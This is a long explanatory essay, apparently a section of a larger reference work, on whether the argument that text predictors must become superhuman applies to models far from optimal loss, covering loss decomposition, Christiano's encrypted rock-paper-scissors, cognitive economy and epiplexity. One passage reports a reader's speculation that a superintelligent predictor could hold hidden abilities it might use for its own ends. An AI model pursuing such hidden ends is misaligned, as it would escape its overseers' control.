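# Does the argument that text predictors must become superhuman apply to models far from optimal loss?

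## How text predictors are scored, and why predicting a person can be harder than being one

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the network slightly after each prediction. A model with only this training is called a base model. Chatbots are base models trained further on feedback or rewards.

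In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting what a person will write can take more intelligence than writing it. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's family of language models.) This challenges the common assumption that a base model can at best become as capable as people because people wrote the text. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit accept Yudkowsky's argument about a perfect predictor, but reply that real models are nowhere near perfect. Knowing how predictors are scored helps explain this disagreement.

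### Tokens, forward passes and loss

Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict a token, the network does one forward pass, which runs the input through a fixed stack of layers and gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The pass includes no written intermediate steps, so the number of layers limits how many operations the network can do in sequence before predicting. During training, the author's actual token is then added to the input for the next pass, whatever the model predicted.

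The score for a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average over many tokens is the loss, and lower is better. Suppose a text reads "The patient's fever" and continues "rose again overnight", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in bits | Loss in nats |
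|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| again | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| overnight | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.39 |

Bits come from base-2 logarithms and nats from natural ones, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The model gave the whole three-word continuation a probability of 1/64, and the 6 bits in the table are minus the base-2 logarithm of that. Some researchers prefer to quote perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss per word in bits, or e raised to that loss in nats. Here it is 4, meaning that on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among four options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), treats loss and perplexity as equivalent and wants AI developers to use them to compare their models. He also treats a predictor as equivalent to a compressor, because a good enough coding scheme can store a text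 in about as many bits as the predictor's total loss on it.

A model's score doesn't depend on whether its guess was sensible. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a medical report that describes a patient with sudden confusion and tremors and breaks off just before the patient's ammonia level. Suppose a model puts 70 percent on "elevated", 20 percent on "normal" and 10 percent on other words, and the report says "normal". The model's loss on that word is 1.61 nats. It would have been 0.36 if the report had said "elevated", which may well have been the better guess.

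How much of this loss could a better model avoid? Say that 60 percent of reports which begin in just this way continue with "elevated" and 40 percent with "normal" (these two figures are invented). A predictor that knew those frequencies and used them as its probabilities would still lose 0.673 nats on average, because the cases really do vary. That amount is the entropy of the next word. The model with 70 and 20 percent loses 0.858 nats on average. The remaining 0.185 nats come from the mismatch between its probabilities and the true ones. In general:

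loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the true distribution

or, with p for the true probabilities and q for the model's,

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q).

To prove the identity, we write −log q as −log p + log (p/q) and average both sides over p. The average of the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Training changes q but not p, so the divergence is the only part of the loss that training can remove.

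One consequence is easy to miss. The entropy depends on what the preceding text settles, with no regard for how hard it is to work out. If the preceding tokens fix the next one completely, its entropy is zero, even when finding it would take a thousand years of calculation. Any loss there is divergence, and a powerful enough predictor could get rid of it. (What the "true distribution" means for a text that someone wrote only once is a further question, and the answer affects how low the loss could go.)

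### The belief in a ceiling

Cleo Nardo (2022), in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, explained why people believe text predictors can't surpass humans, before rejecting that belief. The argument is that a model could always do its job by modelling the people who wrote the text, so it would never need knowledge or skills that no person has. For instance, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't in the training text, and a model gains nothing by knowing it. The same seems to apply to proofs of theorems that no mathematician can prove. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled skilled Google engineers saying that even huge networks would have to stop at human level, because the internet is at human level.

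Nardo answers that people are only the last step in the process that produces text. The internet contains many games played by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person may have typed those games in, but a model that could play at Stockfish's level would predict the moves better, and so reach a lower loss, than one that played like the typist. Nardo allows that perhaps no GPT can learn superhuman chess, because the architecture may be unable to hold a good chess engine. He claims only that human authorship of the text doesn't rule it out.

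In the chess case, a superhuman player had already produced the data, so a defender of the ceiling could still say that a predictor can't exceed the most capable source of its text, human or machine. Yudkowsky's argument rules out this weaker claim too, because in his examples the predictor needs more ability than the source had.

### Yudkowsky's argument and its examples

A text predictor is scored on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next in each text, not on whether it can write something that could pass as human. Yudkowsky borrows a point from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes that produced it. Predicting one particular output of a process can require more ability than producing a typical one. By this argument, a predictor with exactly human abilities still has loss that a more capable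 predictor could remove.

Hardly anyone disputes the scoring rule. Most of the examples are there to support the step from producing to predicting.

The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer picked two primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but a predictor reads from left to right and has to factor the product to predict the primes. Suppose the primes are chosen uniformly at random from those with a hundred digits, and the smaller one is written first. A predictor that cannot factor the product has a loss of roughly 225 nats on the first prime, while one that can has no loss on either prime, since the product determines both. The entropy of the factors given the product is therefore zero, and the whole 225 nats are divergence.

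Text that lists a hash before its plaintext can be harder to predict than to write. A hash function turns a piece of text into a string of characters that looks random. Computing the hash is quick, but recovering the text from it is infeasible if the hash function is good. Someone who posts a hash followed by its plaintext already has the plaintext, but a predictor must break the hash to find it. Yudkowsky uses this case to contrast GPTs with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce samples that a second network can't tell from real ones. The first network could invent a phrase, compute its hash, and output the hash and then the phrase. This doesn't help a predictor, which has to put probability on the phrase that a particular stranger chose. Christiano thought the contrast was badly drawn, since a GAN that had to complete a *given* text would face an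 even harder task. But the point about prediction doesn't depend on the comparison with GANs.

In both cases, the writer did the calculation in the easy direction and then wrote the result first. These are the clearest examples because there is no doubt about what the predictor has to compute. They are also the least like ordinary text, and Yudkowsky says that GPT "obviously isn't going to predict" the factors when the primes are large. Both are counterexamples to the general rule that a predictor never needs more ability than the author, but they don't show what a model will learn.

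**Results sections and news reports.** A scientist writing a results section has already run the experiment. To predict the numbers in it, a model must know enough about the subject to foresee the outcome. A commenter on Nardo's post observed that people who could do that wouldn't have needed the experiment. Similarly, a reporter only has to find out what happened on a given day, while the predictor has to anticipate it, which may be beyond any human. The writer's advantage here is access to the facts, whereas in the prime example it was the direction of the calculation. Some of what the predictor can't foresee will also be due to chance, which is part of the entropy and which no amount of intelligence would remove.

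**Text that took hours or days to write** can be harder to predict than to write, because the author could draft, look things up and revise, while a GPT gets one forward pass for each token, which Yudkowsky put at "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got". His example is a rap battle that takes a human an hour to write. People also improvise rap battles, as a commenter showed with a video, so a polished proof would be a better example. The author may have found the key step on the fourth day, and the predictor must anticipate it within one pass. The lines before the token being predicted help, because they already contain part of the author's work, but the limit on serial steps remains. Nardo, quoted in the same discussion, distinguishes a single pass, which can compute only a restricted class of functions, from a model that generates many tokens and reads its own output, which can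 compute practically anything. A model predicting someone else's text can't write notes for itself between tokens.

Making a mistake takes no skill, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes knowledge of both that person and the right answer. Yudkowsky imagines the predictor as an actress who plays the author and reproduces the author's errors on cue. The errors in her performance don't show that she is as error-prone as the person she plays. Similarly, a base model that continues a clumsy essay clumsily may be predicting well, so its output alone doesn't settle how much it could do.

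Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who is asked to make up random words and says, without any thought, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He asks the reader to imagine a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps read the speaker's entire social media history, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20 percent. Its loss on the word is 1.6 nats, compared with 13.8 for a predictor that gave that exact word one chance in a million. To reach the lower loss, the mind would have to infer from very thin evidence who is speaking and what is going on in that person's head. Yudkowsky guesses that this inference is much harder mental work than saying "mongo". It is not obvious that any amount of reading could make the word that likely. If the speaker's choice was partly chance, that part is entropy, and even the best predictor could not remove it from its loss.

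Yudkowsky added that he wasn't claiming GPTs had reached the level of such a mind, and wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was still less smart than a human in many ways. Prediction has improved since then. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, fitted a line with one bend to these figures. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. These rates don't show how far the models still are from optimal loss, though, and results on code may not hold for other text.

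### What the examples leave open

Yudkowsky's post also argues that because predicting text is a different and harder task than being a human, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. This inference is weaker. One later reviewer of the post remarked that whether GPTs think differently should depend on whether their training task is different, and that its being harder adds little. Scott Alexander questions the argument from difference too. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he argues that human brains also learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, and that the training goal doesn't describe the resulting thinking in either case. For example, a person who learned arithmetic partly by predicting a teacher's next word still just does arithmetic.

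Superhuman skill at predicting an activity may not require superhuman skill at the activity itself. A commenter called titotal, replying to Yudkowsky, proposed training a GPT on every chess game between humans and none involving computers. As its predictions improved, it would become a superb model of Magnus Carlsen, for many years the world's top-rated player, including his lapses. It would not obviously play better than Carlsen, and titotal expected the chess engine Stockfish to crush it. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, answered that texts often state the outcome before the events. If some game records name the winner first, a good enough predictor could be asked to continue a game recorded as a win for White, and its play might then be superhuman. Titotal replied that this would still be pattern-matching on human games.

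Nobody in the exchange ran the experiment, but titotal's case narrows the conclusion. The predictor of Carlsen needs an ability that Carlsen lacks, foreseeing his moves from outside, which is different from being better at chess. The extra ability is one that people would want for its own sake in the prime, hash and results examples, while in the "mongo" example it is skill at reading people.

### What Yudkowsky said he was claiming

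In the post's most quoted sentence, Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the GPT training task is harder than being an actual human. Kulveit objected to the comparison, and Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he was rebutting the claim that training on human text is only imitation and so can't make a model smarter than the text. He meant to compare the training task with being an actual human at an actual human's level of ability, which is not enough to do what GPTs are trained to do. He was not claiming that prediction would be harder than the tasks humans evolved to solve if both were done perfectly, and he agreed that such a claim would be false.

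Later versions of the argument are about as modest. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says outright that it isn't arguing that language models in particular will learn enough to automate science, only that human text is not a fundamental limitation. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, published in the newsletter AGI Friday in mid-2026, gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write case histories of a new disease that none of them understands, recording that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever. A model that predicts the fever accurately, case after case, must have learned something about the disease that no doctor knew. This may be the most persuasive of the examples, because it doesn't require a feat like breaking a hash. The model would only need to find a modest regularity spread over more reports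 than any one doctor reads.

These arguments can support three different claims, and the dispute is hard to follow unless they stay apart.

The *limit claim* is that a perfect or nearly perfect predictor of human text would have capabilities beyond those of the people who wrote it. The example with primes is enough to show this for a perfect predictor, provided that the text contains such lists. It is less clear how far the claim holds for nearly perfect predictors.

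The *incentive claim* is that training still rewards better prediction after a model has reached human ability. Another reviewer thought that Yudkowsky's post made only this claim, and that it was a valid answer to the belief that human ability is a ceiling. The claim is consistent with how the loss is calculated, since wherever divergence remains, some change to the model's probabilities would lower the loss. This doesn't establish whether training can find that change in a network of a given size.

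The *necessity claim* is that a model at a given loss must already have some capability beyond those of the people who wrote its training text. Neither the examples nor Yudkowsky's clarification establishes this for any particular loss. Lists of prime products and of hashes with their inputs make up so little of the internet that a model could fail on all of them and its average loss would hardly change.

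## The objection that real models are nowhere near the optimum

In the comments on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano agreed that a GPT is best thought of as a predictor, that we should expect it to think very differently from a person, and that in the limit it will become much smarter than a person. He also accepted that training on this loss "could produce wildly superhuman systems", but he objected to the sentence about "naked mathematical truth". He wrote that a predictor can keep improving almost indefinitely and that GPT is nowhere near the upper limit, so it isn't very meaningful to talk about how difficult the task is.

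Another commenter, antimonyanthony, didn't see why a task's difficulty should stop mattering just because training ends well short of the limit. Christiano answered by describing a game.

### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

In this version of rock-paper-scissors, you see your opponent's move before you choose your own, but only in a form encrypted with RSA, a widely used method that relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. To win every round, a player has to break the encryption. In that sense, Christiano wrote, the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. But a trained network that wins 33 percent of its rounds does no better than a player choosing at random. In the sense that matters for judging this network, Christiano thought, the game is easier than proving the theorem.

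We can put this in terms of loss. Suppose that the opponent chooses each move equally often and that the player has to state a probability for each move. A player who ignores the encrypted message gives each move 1/3 and has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats a round. The message determines the move, so the entropy is zero and a predictor with unlimited computation would have a loss of 0. The whole 1.10 nats are excess loss, and a player can have all of it while knowing nothing about cryptography. (The opponent does need to mix some random padding into the move before encrypting it. Otherwise a player could encrypt "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with the public key and see which result matches.)

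A small change brings the game closer to ordinary text, which has easy patterns as well as hard ones. Suppose the opponent repeats the previous move 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. A player who notices the habit can exploit it without decrypting anything:

| Player | Rounds won | Loss in nats | Breaks the encryption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly | 33% | 1.10 | No |
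| Knows the opponent's habit | 90% | 0.39 | No |
| Decrypts the move | 100% | 0 | Yes |

Learning the habit removes almost two thirds of the excess loss, which falls from 1.10 to 0.39. That drop might look like progress towards perfect play, but the player is no closer to breaking RSA, which perfect play requires.

This is a serious problem for the necessity claim, which is that a model at a given loss must already have some capability beyond that of the people who wrote its training text. Although perfect prediction requires an extraordinary ability, a model with a higher loss may have none of it. Defending the claim for a real model would require showing that no predictor without the ability could reach that model's loss. However, we can't use the game to judge how close real models are to the optimum. GPT-4 had learned much more about text than a player who guesses evenly has learned about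 this game, and Christiano didn't suggest otherwise.

### "Harder" at what level of performance?

Christiano also compared GPTs with people. If we describe humans as optimising something too, an obvious candidate is genetic fitness, and no human comes anywhere near the maximum. He guessed that nearly perfect fitness is harder to achieve than a nearly perfect loss on text, and that reaching GPT-4's loss on its task is probably much easier than doing the human task at a human level. He didn't argue for either guess, but they show how much the answer depends on which levels of performance we compare.

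Kulveit pressed the same point. He thought that comparing the hardness of "the GPT task" with that of "being an actual human" was mostly a type error, like asking whether chess is harder than being a good swimmer. The comparison makes sense only when a level of performance is specified for each task. He took the human task to be predicting sensory input, such as the activity of the light receptors in the eye, which is close to the view of the brain that Scott Alexander later defended. Kulveit argued that, with unlimited resources, this task is as hard as predicting the internet, because either one would require understanding everything that can be understood in the observable universe. He gave the example of a friend who worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson. That work requires a human brain to have a predictive model of the combined results of a very large number of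 particle collisions, after detectors and computers have processed them.

Their answers differ, partly because they chose different human tasks:

| Which is harder? | Christiano | Kulveit |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect text prediction, or the human task done perfectly | Probably the human task | About equal |
| Text prediction at GPT-4's level, or the human task at an ordinary human level | Probably the human task, by a lot | No clear order |
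| Perfect text prediction, or the human task at an ordinary human level | Text prediction | Text prediction, but the comparison isn't very informative |

Only the last comparison gives the result that Yudkowsky stated, and his later clarification amounts to saying that he meant that one. Someone who believes that human authorship of the text limits the model's ability can learn something from this comparison, but it doesn't show what a model can do at its present loss.

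Kulveit saw no clear order in the middle row because GPT-4 predicts text better than people can but couldn't live as a person. He added that failing at one task doesn't put one mind below another. For example, his phone can store a random number with fifty thousand digits and he can't, but that doesn't make the phone smarter than he is.

He also denied that giving a system a hard task makes it clever. He offered another commenter a million dollars for proving within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science, and asked whether the offer had made the commenter any smarter. The commenter admitted that it hadn't, but reported having predicted the sensory input of those five minutes pretty well, since they had passed in a quiet room. The commenter's serious point was that developers are pushing GPTs to predict better as fast as they can, and nobody does that to an individual human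 brain. Kulveit didn't accept that this made the tasks different in kind, because brains also adjust themselves when a prediction fails. The difference he found frightening was that human brains don't multiply in size every few months. If he is right, forecasts of what a model will be able to do should be based on its size, architecture and training, and the difficulty of perfect prediction is little help.

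### What a limited predictor learns first

Kulveit also objected that humans and GPTs both have limited computation and need to use it where it reduces prediction error most, which he called a problem of cognitive economy.

Some invented figures show how strongly this works against the most striking examples. Suppose a network has room to learn one more thing. It could learn a habit of phrasing that comes up once in every thousand tokens. If predicting it cut the loss by half a nat each time, the average loss would fall by 0.0005 nats. Learning to factor the products of hundred-digit primes would instead cut the loss by about 225 nats each time, but if such a list entry turns up once in ten billion tokens, the average loss would fall by only about 0.00000002 nats. Even if both took up the same room in the network, learning the phrasing would lower the average loss roughly 22,000 times as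 much. Factoring would surely take up far more room, if a single forward pass could do it at all.

Kulveit applied this reasoning to the speaker who makes up random words and ends with "mongo". When he tried to imagine a mind that could give that word a 20 percent probability, he found himself "in the realm of weird and incomprehensible Gods". Such a mind would need so much data and spare computation that he placed it far beyond superintelligence. He thought a merely very smart mind would see that the words were random and spend little effort on them. He worried that the example confuses readers' intuitions about a system that is moderately hard to understand by replacing it with one that is much harder.

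He made a similar point about predicting people's mistakes, which he divided into systematic and random ones. If someone always forgets to carry the one when adding, the simplest way to predict their sums is often to add in the same faulty way, and a predictor that does this works much as the person does. Random mistakes are more like lottery numbers. Some people try to predict lottery numbers because they would gain a lot by succeeding, but we can't conclude much about those people from how hard the task is. For the same reason, Kulveit wrote, asking what the loss function would reward "in principle tells you very little about what the system will do".

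Cognitive economy accounts well for primes, hashes and "mongo", which all either take a great deal of computation to predict or are partly a matter of chance. It accounts less well for AGI Friday's example of doctors whose case histories contain a pattern that none of them has noticed. That pattern isn't random, and finding it doesn't require an impossible amount of computation. A predictor with limited capacity might learn it while still far from the optimum, if the disease appears in enough reports. So cognitive economy is a reason to expect some superhuman abilities much later than others, and perhaps never, but not a reason to expect none.

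Kulveit himself thought that GPT-4 was already superhuman in one respect, its breadth. Its task is to model the writing of all humanity, and a single human mind is badly suited to that. He gave the example of recommending products to a hundred million Amazon customers. A person would do this worse than Amazon's software, but might well do better for one customer they had studied closely. Breadth is an advantage over any individual author. But a model can get it by training on more text than anyone could read, so it isn't evidence of the deeper inference that Yudkowsky's examples were meant to illustrate.

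### Doubts that prediction will ever get so good

One commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, was more dismissive. The commenter agreed that an approximately perfect predictor would have to be very smart, in a very weird way, but asked why anyone should care. The commenter saw no reason to think that the architectures in use could ever predict that well at any realistic size and with any realistic amount of training text. The internet surely contains worked examples of how to generate RSA keys, so a truly perfect predictor would have to factor an enormous number to finish a sentence that lists its prime factors. The commenter added that anyone who wants others to worry about such a predictor has the burden of showing that it is plausible.

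Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky was only rebutting the belief in a ceiling and hadn't forecast that any GPT would become nearly perfect. The commenter also accused the sceptic of "assuming the conclusion", since the dispute was about whether these architectures can reach dangerous capabilities, and added that a system wouldn't need to reverse hashes to be dangerous.

The sceptic had claimed only that the power of an implausibly good predictor is no evidence of whether GPTs would be dangerous at plausible levels of performance, not that they could never be dangerous. There is a lot of room between GPT-4's loss and the optimum, and models could gain important abilities anywhere in it. Christiano, who also thought that GPTs were far from the limit, expected AI to transform the world well before it came close. But neither the accusation of circularity nor the possibility of further progress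 shows how much progress to expect, or what a model could do after a given amount. That would require an estimate of the loss at which some particular ability becomes unavoidable, and nobody in the exchange offered one.

None of this contradicts the claim that a perfect or nearly perfect predictor would have capabilities beyond those of the people whose text it predicts. Christiano and the sceptic both accepted that claim, and Kulveit wrote that "in the limit the task is of unlimited difficulty". They disagreed with Yudkowsky, and to some extent with each other, about how much the limit matters to anyone building or using real models.

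### Which way training pushes at human ability

The simplest defence of Yudkowsky came from a commenter called BabyBeluga, who told Christiano that the post was aimed at readers who had spent far less time on the subject. Christiano had granted only in passing that training could produce wildly superhuman systems. BabyBeluga considered this the whole point of the post and said that many very smart people don't find it obvious at all. BabyBeluga seems right about the post's purpose, but accepting this defence means conceding that the post was never a good source of predictions about models at realistic losses.

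A more ambitious defence came later, when LessWrong's members reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Kulveit wrote a harsh review, saying that the post reached a correct conclusion by invalid reasoning and that readers had rewarded the conclusion and the famous author. Another reviewer answered that Kulveit had concentrated on the minimum of the loss, while Yudkowsky was talking about its gradient, meaning the direction in which small changes to the network would reduce the loss. If a model has roughly human abilities and a little more ability would still improve its predictions, training still pushes its abilities upwards, however far away the minimum is.

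Kulveit replied that he had never denied this. He objected only to Yudkowsky drawing a conclusion about how GPTs will think from a comparison of two tasks' difficulty. Another reviewer saw nothing wrong with the comparison, provided that "being an actual human" means being as good at the task as humans actually are. The reviewer added that the comparison then holds for practically any task, including playing chess and calculating the digits of pi, and that training a system on one of those wouldn't guarantee that it stopped at human level either. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had intended this reading of the phrase.

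On that reading, Christiano's objection doesn't refute the post, because a model can be very far from the optimum and still have something to gain from exceeding human ability. But the claim is also much weaker. If it holds for digits of pi as much as for text, we can't use it to predict how soon, or in what order, a text predictor will pass particular human abilities.

Even where a better predictor exists, the gradient may not lead to it. In encrypted rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the encryption is sound, a player who has worked out half of a method for breaking it wins no more often than one who hasn't begun. Breaking the encryption would lower the loss, but partial progress doesn't, so training can't reward it. Almost breaking a good hash function doesn't help anyone predict the plaintext either. For hashes, then, it is far from obvious that the gradient points beyond human ability,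 though the reviewer thought Yudkowsky's examples made this obvious.

In other examples, partial progress does lower the loss. Suppose an experiment has two possible outcomes, and scientists can do no better than guess. A model that gives the actual result a probability of 60 percent has a loss 0.18 nats lower than theirs, and raising that probability to 70 percent lowers the loss by another 0.15. Likewise, a model that has learned part of the pattern in the doctors' case histories already predicts the next symptom a little better. The incentive claim, that training still rewards better prediction after a model has reached human ability, therefore holds for problems like these. But training may not improve the model's science next, because a network that forecasts experiments as well as a scientist may still have plenty to learn about names, dates, formatting and the habits of particular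 authors, and learning any of these might reduce its loss more easily.

### Does improvement slow down near human level?

In December 2023, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt went further, arguing from similar considerations that base models naturally scale to somewhere near human ability. He said it would be a "mistake-in-principle" to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far into the superhuman range.

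Cotton-Barratt did not deny the limit claim. He asked readers to imagine a predictor that knew the true distribution of human writing. It would need models of people about as rich as the people themselves, and it might contain more knowledge of the world than humanity has. Machine learning could never produce it from existing text with a finite amount of computing. The best model one could get by using all the world's present computers for a year would fall well short, and he described actual models as "inebriated" versions of that one. His example was a sentence that asks for the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit number. The ideal predictor would probably get this right most of the time, while the best attainable model would almost always get it wrong, because a single forward pass doesn't allow enough computation to work out the answer.

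Cotton-Barratt argued that human ability is a special level for a base model, because the model acquires its human abilities by emulating what humans write. This was a reply to the common argument that nothing is special about that level, so an AI improving rapidly towards it will probably go rapidly past it. While the model is worse than the people it learns from, it can improve a great deal by reproducing their knowledge and ways of reasoning, but this source of improvement runs out once it does that well. Kulveit similarly argued that copying what people have already worked out is the easiest way to predict them as long as there is more to copy, and that working out something new is likely to be harder.

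He made two exceptions. He thought models might well go far beyond human level in abilities that come from the training process rather than the content of the text, such as learning a language or generalising from patterns, but not in knowing the law or giving strategic advice. He also thought developers could make models superhuman by other means. They can train a model further on how well it performs a task, or build software that breaks up a problem and feeds the model's answers back to it as new prompts.

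One reader, surprised that nobody had objected, had come round to Yudkowsky's view that the limit of predicting human text is superintelligence, with hidden abilities that the model might use for its own ends or that people might draw out for theirs. The reader also pointed out that some of the training text doesn't come from a human mind, such as the printed results of statistical software, and that a model that could predict those results would already be superhuman in some domains. Cotton-Barratt answered that he had never said scaled-up models would do nothing superhuman. He had claimed that the trend would break near human level, because the mechanism behind it would stop working and the alternatives would probably be slower.

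The appeal to the limit doesn't weaken that position, since Cotton-Barratt accepts the limit claim and denies only that scaling gets close to it. The point about statistical software is stronger, because a model can't learn to predict the software's results by copying how a person thinks. How much this matters depends on how much such text exists and how easily a network can learn to predict it.

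A further difficulty is that a model might need to surpass people in some ways before it can copy them well. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu asked habryka whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output successfully mirrored human output. Habryka strongly predicted that it would develop many vastly superhuman capabilities, including remembering far more facts than any human alive, predicting the next token far better, and writing code much faster. Cotton-Barratt could accept all of these, because he expected the slowdown in abilities such as legal knowledge and strategic judgement, where the model learns what to say from people who already know it. Legal knowledge looks like an odd example, though, if a model can remember more law than any lawyer.

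Developers no longer train chatbots only on prediction, so the success of recent chatbots doesn't settle the matter. *Next token prediction is a misleading term*, a LessWrong post from 2026, explains that reinforcement learning scores a model's whole response and then makes similar responses more or less likely. The model is no longer trained to match a particular author's next word. This kind of training depends less on the quality of the original text and can reach superhuman levels. A chatbot that outperforms experts after such training may have gained that ability by one of the routes that Cotton-Barratt left open. In 2024, a reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called the question of a GPT trained only on human text "academic" for much the same reason. To test Cotton-Barratt's prediction, researchers would have to compare successive base models and see whether their ability at something like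 strategic advice levels off while their loss continues to fall.

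## What the lowest possible loss is, and how far current models are from it

Christiano wrote that GPT was nowhere near the upper limit of prediction, but he gave no figure for the limit or for GPT's distance from it. Both depend on what counts as optimal. Three standards are in use, and a model can be close to one but far from another.

The *unbounded optimum* is the loss of a predictor that knows the true distribution of the text and has unlimited computation. It equals the entropy of the text.

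The *attainable optimum* is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach within a stated limit on computation and training data. It falls as that limit rises.

Researchers estimate the *fitted floor* by training many models of different sizes, fitting a curve to their losses, and calculating where the curve would level off if the model and its training data grew without limit.

The lowest loss possible with unlimited computation can be far below the lowest loss attainable in practice, as in text that lists a hash before its plaintext. Suppose a website lists random passwords, each made of 20 characters from an alphabet of 64, and prints each password's 256-bit hash in front of it. Each password has 120 bits of entropy.

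| Order on the page | Predictor | Loss on the hash | Loss on the password | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash first | Unlimited computation | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Hash first | Feasible | 256 | 120 | 376 |
| Password first | Unlimited computation | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Password first | Feasible | 0 | 120 | 120 |

With unlimited computation, a predictor can hash every possible password in advance. It then knows which hashes can occur, so its loss on the hash is 120 bits rather than 256. Practically every hash belongs to only one password, so its loss on the password is close to zero. A feasible predictor can't distinguish a good hash from random bits and can't work backwards from it, so it has the full loss on both. When the password comes first, a feasible predictor only has to compute the hash, which is easy. (A single forward pass of a present-day network may not have enough sequential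 steps even for that.)

If the hash function is as good as cryptographers believe, any predictor that anyone could build has a loss at least 256 bits above the unbounded optimum on each hash-first line, though its loss may be exactly the attainable optimum.

We can easily calculate the unbounded optimum for the password list because we chose the distribution ourselves. A person writes a particular essay only once, so there are no frequencies to compare with a predictor's probabilities. Researchers usually treat a collection of text as a sample from a larger source, such as all the pages a web crawler might have downloaded, and test the model on pages held out of training. But after a few dozen words, a page is almost always unique even within that source. To say how likely each continuation was, we have to imagine what else people might have written after the same beginning. Whether 20 percent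 was the right probability for "mongo", for example, depends on which speakers and states of mind could have produced the words before it. The entropy of ordinary text therefore depends partly on how we define it.

### Entropy for a predictor with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, developed a version of entropy for predictors that can't do unlimited calculation. They start with a text X of n bits and a time limit T, and consider every program that can generate texts of that length, and calculate the probability of any given one, within T(n) steps. From these they choose the program P that minimises

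length of P in bits + expected loss of P on X in bits.

The expected loss of the chosen program is the text's *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X), which measures how much of the text still looks random to the limited predictor. The length of the program is the text's *epiplexity*, S_T(X) (from "epistemic complexity"), which measures how much structure the predictor can use. Random digits have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program that assigns every digit the same probability predicts them as well as any other. A text that only repeats "01" has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity.

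The time-bounded entropy divided by the number of tokens is close to the attainable optimum. The two differ because Finzi and colleagues minimise the sum of the program's length and its loss, so a longer program with a slightly lower loss per token is chosen only if there is enough text for the reduction in total loss to outweigh the extra length.

One of their theorems concerns pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that expand a random seed of k bits into n bits that no reasonably fast test can tell from random ones. Cryptographers believe such programs exist, though nobody has proved it. The output has only k bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it. For a predictor limited to polynomial time, however, the entropy is at least n − 2 − nε bits, where ε is negligibly small. If a program expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the lowest possible total loss is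 256 bits for a predictor with unlimited computation, but about a million bits for one limited to polynomial time. The epiplexity stays roughly constant however long the output is, so a limited predictor has almost nothing to learn from such text.

Another theorem covers a case closer to the hashes, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse and that give a different output for each input. With unlimited computation, the total entropy of an input and its output is the same whichever comes first. Finzi and colleagues proved that for a predictor with limited computation, the total is higher when the output comes first. But the guaranteed difference is only somewhat more than log n bits, which is about 7 bits when n is 120. The theorem doesn't establish the full 120 bits in the password table, which rest on the usual assumptions about good hash functions.

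They also trained small networks on artificial data. In one experiment, a program started with a row of 32 cells, each either on or off, and applied a simple rule four times. The rule set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The network received the starting row with h cells removed and had to predict the final row. The program only had to follow the rule and delete some cells, but a good predictor has to infer the missing cells as more of the final row appears. The network's loss settled at h bits, the lowest possible value, since the missing cells were random. The computation required to reach that loss grew exponentially with h.

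This is a small working example of Yudkowsky's claim that predicting a process can take more ability than carrying it out, and here training did produce that ability. It also supports Kulveit's point about limited resources. Each additional missing cell made the inference require much more computation, so a developer with a fixed budget would have had to stop at some value of h. In an easier version, the network was given a partial table of probabilities for a sequence of symbols and had to estimate the missing part from the sequence. It first learned to use the visible part of the table, then reached the theoretical optimum in this version too.

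The order of a text can affect how much a network learns from it. Finzi and colleagues found that records of chess games were harder to predict when the final position came before the moves instead of after them. Networks trained on the harder order had a higher final loss, but were later better at judging who was ahead in a position. So a higher loss doesn't always mean a network has learned less, at least when the networks trained on different texts.

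### How much entropy English has

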